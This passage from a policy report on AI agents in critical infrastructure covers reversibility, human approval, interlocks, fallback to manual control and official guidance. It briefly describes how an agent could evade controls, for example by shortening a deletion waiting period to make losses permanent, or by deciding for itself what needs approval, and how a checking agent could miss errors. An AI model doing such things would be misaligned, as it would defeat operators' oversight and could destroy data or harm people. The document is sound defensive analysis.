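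Operators can make deletions reversible by having the platform switch the environment off and keep its data for 30 days. If an agent chooses the wrong environment, it causes an outage, which an engineer can end by switching the environment back on. This protects the data only if someone notices the mistake within 30 days. The agent must also be unable to shorten the waiting period, because it could otherwise cause a permanent loss by combining two actions that are each reversible.

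Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, publishing customers' records or releasing untreated water. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions first, and they say the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Boris Tane's plan, in which agents would call a person only for something novel, conflicts with this if the agents decide what counts as novel.

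**Independent interlocks.** An interlock prevents a dangerous action regardless of what the controller commands, like the switch that turns off a microwave oven when someone opens the door. The gate in front of the cloud-repair agent is a software interlock. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* develops a method for judging systems with two different channels without measuring how the channels' failures depend on each other. The method extends earlier work by Littlewood and John Rushby, and the central idea of that earlier work also applies to an agent with an interlock.

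Operators can estimate the probability q that the interlock has any flaw at all, instead of how often it fails. Let p be the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action in a given task. If the evidence for the two figures is unrelated, the probability that a harmful action gets through is at most p × q. With p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, this is one in 100,000. This bound is cautious because it treats a flawed interlock as one that never works.

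An interlock needs to be simple for this to help, since nobody could plausibly argue that a complicated one has only a 1% chance of containing a flaw. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check tasks before the first one carries them out. The second agent might notice problems that no rule covers, but it is complicated and certain to have flaws of its own. If it uses the same model as the first or reads the same mislabelled inventory, it may approve the mistakes it should catch.

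CISA and its partners want every industrial process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops relying on the AI. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. One remedy they propose is training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

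A fallback also needs enough people. An agent that handles a million tasks a month handles about 1,370 an hour. If each task would take an engineer 20 minutes, replacing the agent would require more than 450 engineers working at the same time. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which tasks can wait. It can test the fallback by switching the agent off for a few hours on a quiet day.

**Varied suppliers.** A second model from another company protects the operator if the first provider has an outage, withdraws the model or releases a bad update. It gives only partial protection against bad decisions, because models from different companies can share weaknesses. The second model also needs its own tests and list of failures, or the operator will switch to an unfamiliar agent during an emergency. Conventional automation can do less than a second model, but it is less likely to fail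 for the same reasons as the first model.

### What official guidance asks for

The directorate and its partners conclude that organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until security practices, tests and standards mature. They put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. In doing so, they accept that no operator will have a complete list of unexpected behaviours. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to increase the agents' access and autonomy in stages. When announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) stressed that agents should not have "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

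The agencies also recommend STPA, because they consider analysing components separately to be insufficient. For investigating incidents, they recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a related method for finding causes across the whole system. They don't estimate how many hazards either method would miss.

For industrial plant, CISA and its partners advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need without AI. If not, they recommend testing the AI on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that aren't in production, and only then on the plant itself. The agencies write that adding AI to a plant's network "inevitably generates new failure states", and they want operators to cover these in their safety procedures and incident plans. Operators can plan only for failure states they know about, but instructions for bypassing the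 AI would be useful in any failure state.

The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to address part of this gap. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST would write a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, a guide to applying its general AI risk framework in those sectors. NIST plans to cover the need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation (losing some functions without failing completely) and fail-safe operation. The note doesn't set any requirements yet, and NIST is asking operators and others to contribute.

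Deterministic behaviour will be the hardest of these to reconcile with general-purpose models. Even with the randomness removed, a slightly different input can produce a very different answer. Some of Sheh and Stanley's examples suggest that it would be better to require determinism only from the parts that provide safety. These examples include autonomous robots with "deterministic fail-safe controllers", and agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested and verified guardrails. An operator could test such a controller or guardrail far more thoroughly than the model it restrains.

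Pendleton and colleagues, in their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, are more concerned with timing. They argue that AI is being adopted faster than people can guard against its risks, and that safeguards will become very expensive to add once AI is built into critical systems. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to gradually replace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene. If they are right, manual fallback is the most urgent of the measures above, because a company can restore an agent's old permissions in minutes but may need years to train new operators.

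### The case for wide autonomy

Many operators want to give agents more authority than the agencies recommend, and they have good reasons. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes the goal as "zero-touch recovery", in which systems repair common faults themselves and people intervene only in novel conditions.

The main reason to let an agent act without approval is speed. If an on-call engineer takes 15 minutes to wake up, read the agent's proposal and approve it, an agent that acts alone saves that time in every outage. If a wrong repair causes a 13-hour interruption, the length reported for the Cost Explorer incident, acting alone reduces total downtime as long as fewer than one repair in 52 goes wrong. If engineers can undo a wrong repair within an hour, the threshold rises to one in four. Autonomy is therefore more worthwhile, as well as safer, when actions are reversible.

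This calculation assumes that the engineer would have caught every wrong repair. A tired engineer would miss some, which further strengthens the case for autonomy. But the calculation counts only downtime, so it doesn't justify letting an agent act alone where a mistake could permanently destroy data or injure someone.

The Australian Signals Directorate reports that attackers use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale, which gives defenders another reason to act fast. If an intruder can copy a database in five minutes, a defence that waits 15 minutes for approval will fail. Disconnecting one suspicious machine is quick and usually reversible, so it is a good candidate for automatic action.

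Staff shortages matter too. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small utility may not have that many staff, so without an AI agent, an alarm at three in the morning may go unanswered.

People also make mistakes, especially in emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and information overload narrow people's attention and make misjudgements more common. But they think people remain better at interpreting an unfamiliar situation and at deciding what matters most. They therefore recommend four kinds of oversight for different tasks:

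| Form of oversight | Person's role | Recommended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approves each high-impact action | Restoring and reconfiguring services |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery |

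Full automation is easiest to justify for work that people are too slow to do, but general-purpose models are also too slow for much of it. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment. Conventional controllers already balance loads within milliseconds, and operators can test them more thoroughly than general-purpose models.

Sharma and Pursiainen would require a person's approval for restoring services, which is much of the work that operators most want agents to do alone. A blanket rule is probably too strict, since restarting a server that stores no data is very different from rebuilding a database. An operator could let the agent restart such servers at any hour but require approval to rebuild a database. It's harder to decide what the agent should do during a major outage, because fast repairs help most then, but conditions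 also differ most from those the agent was tested in.
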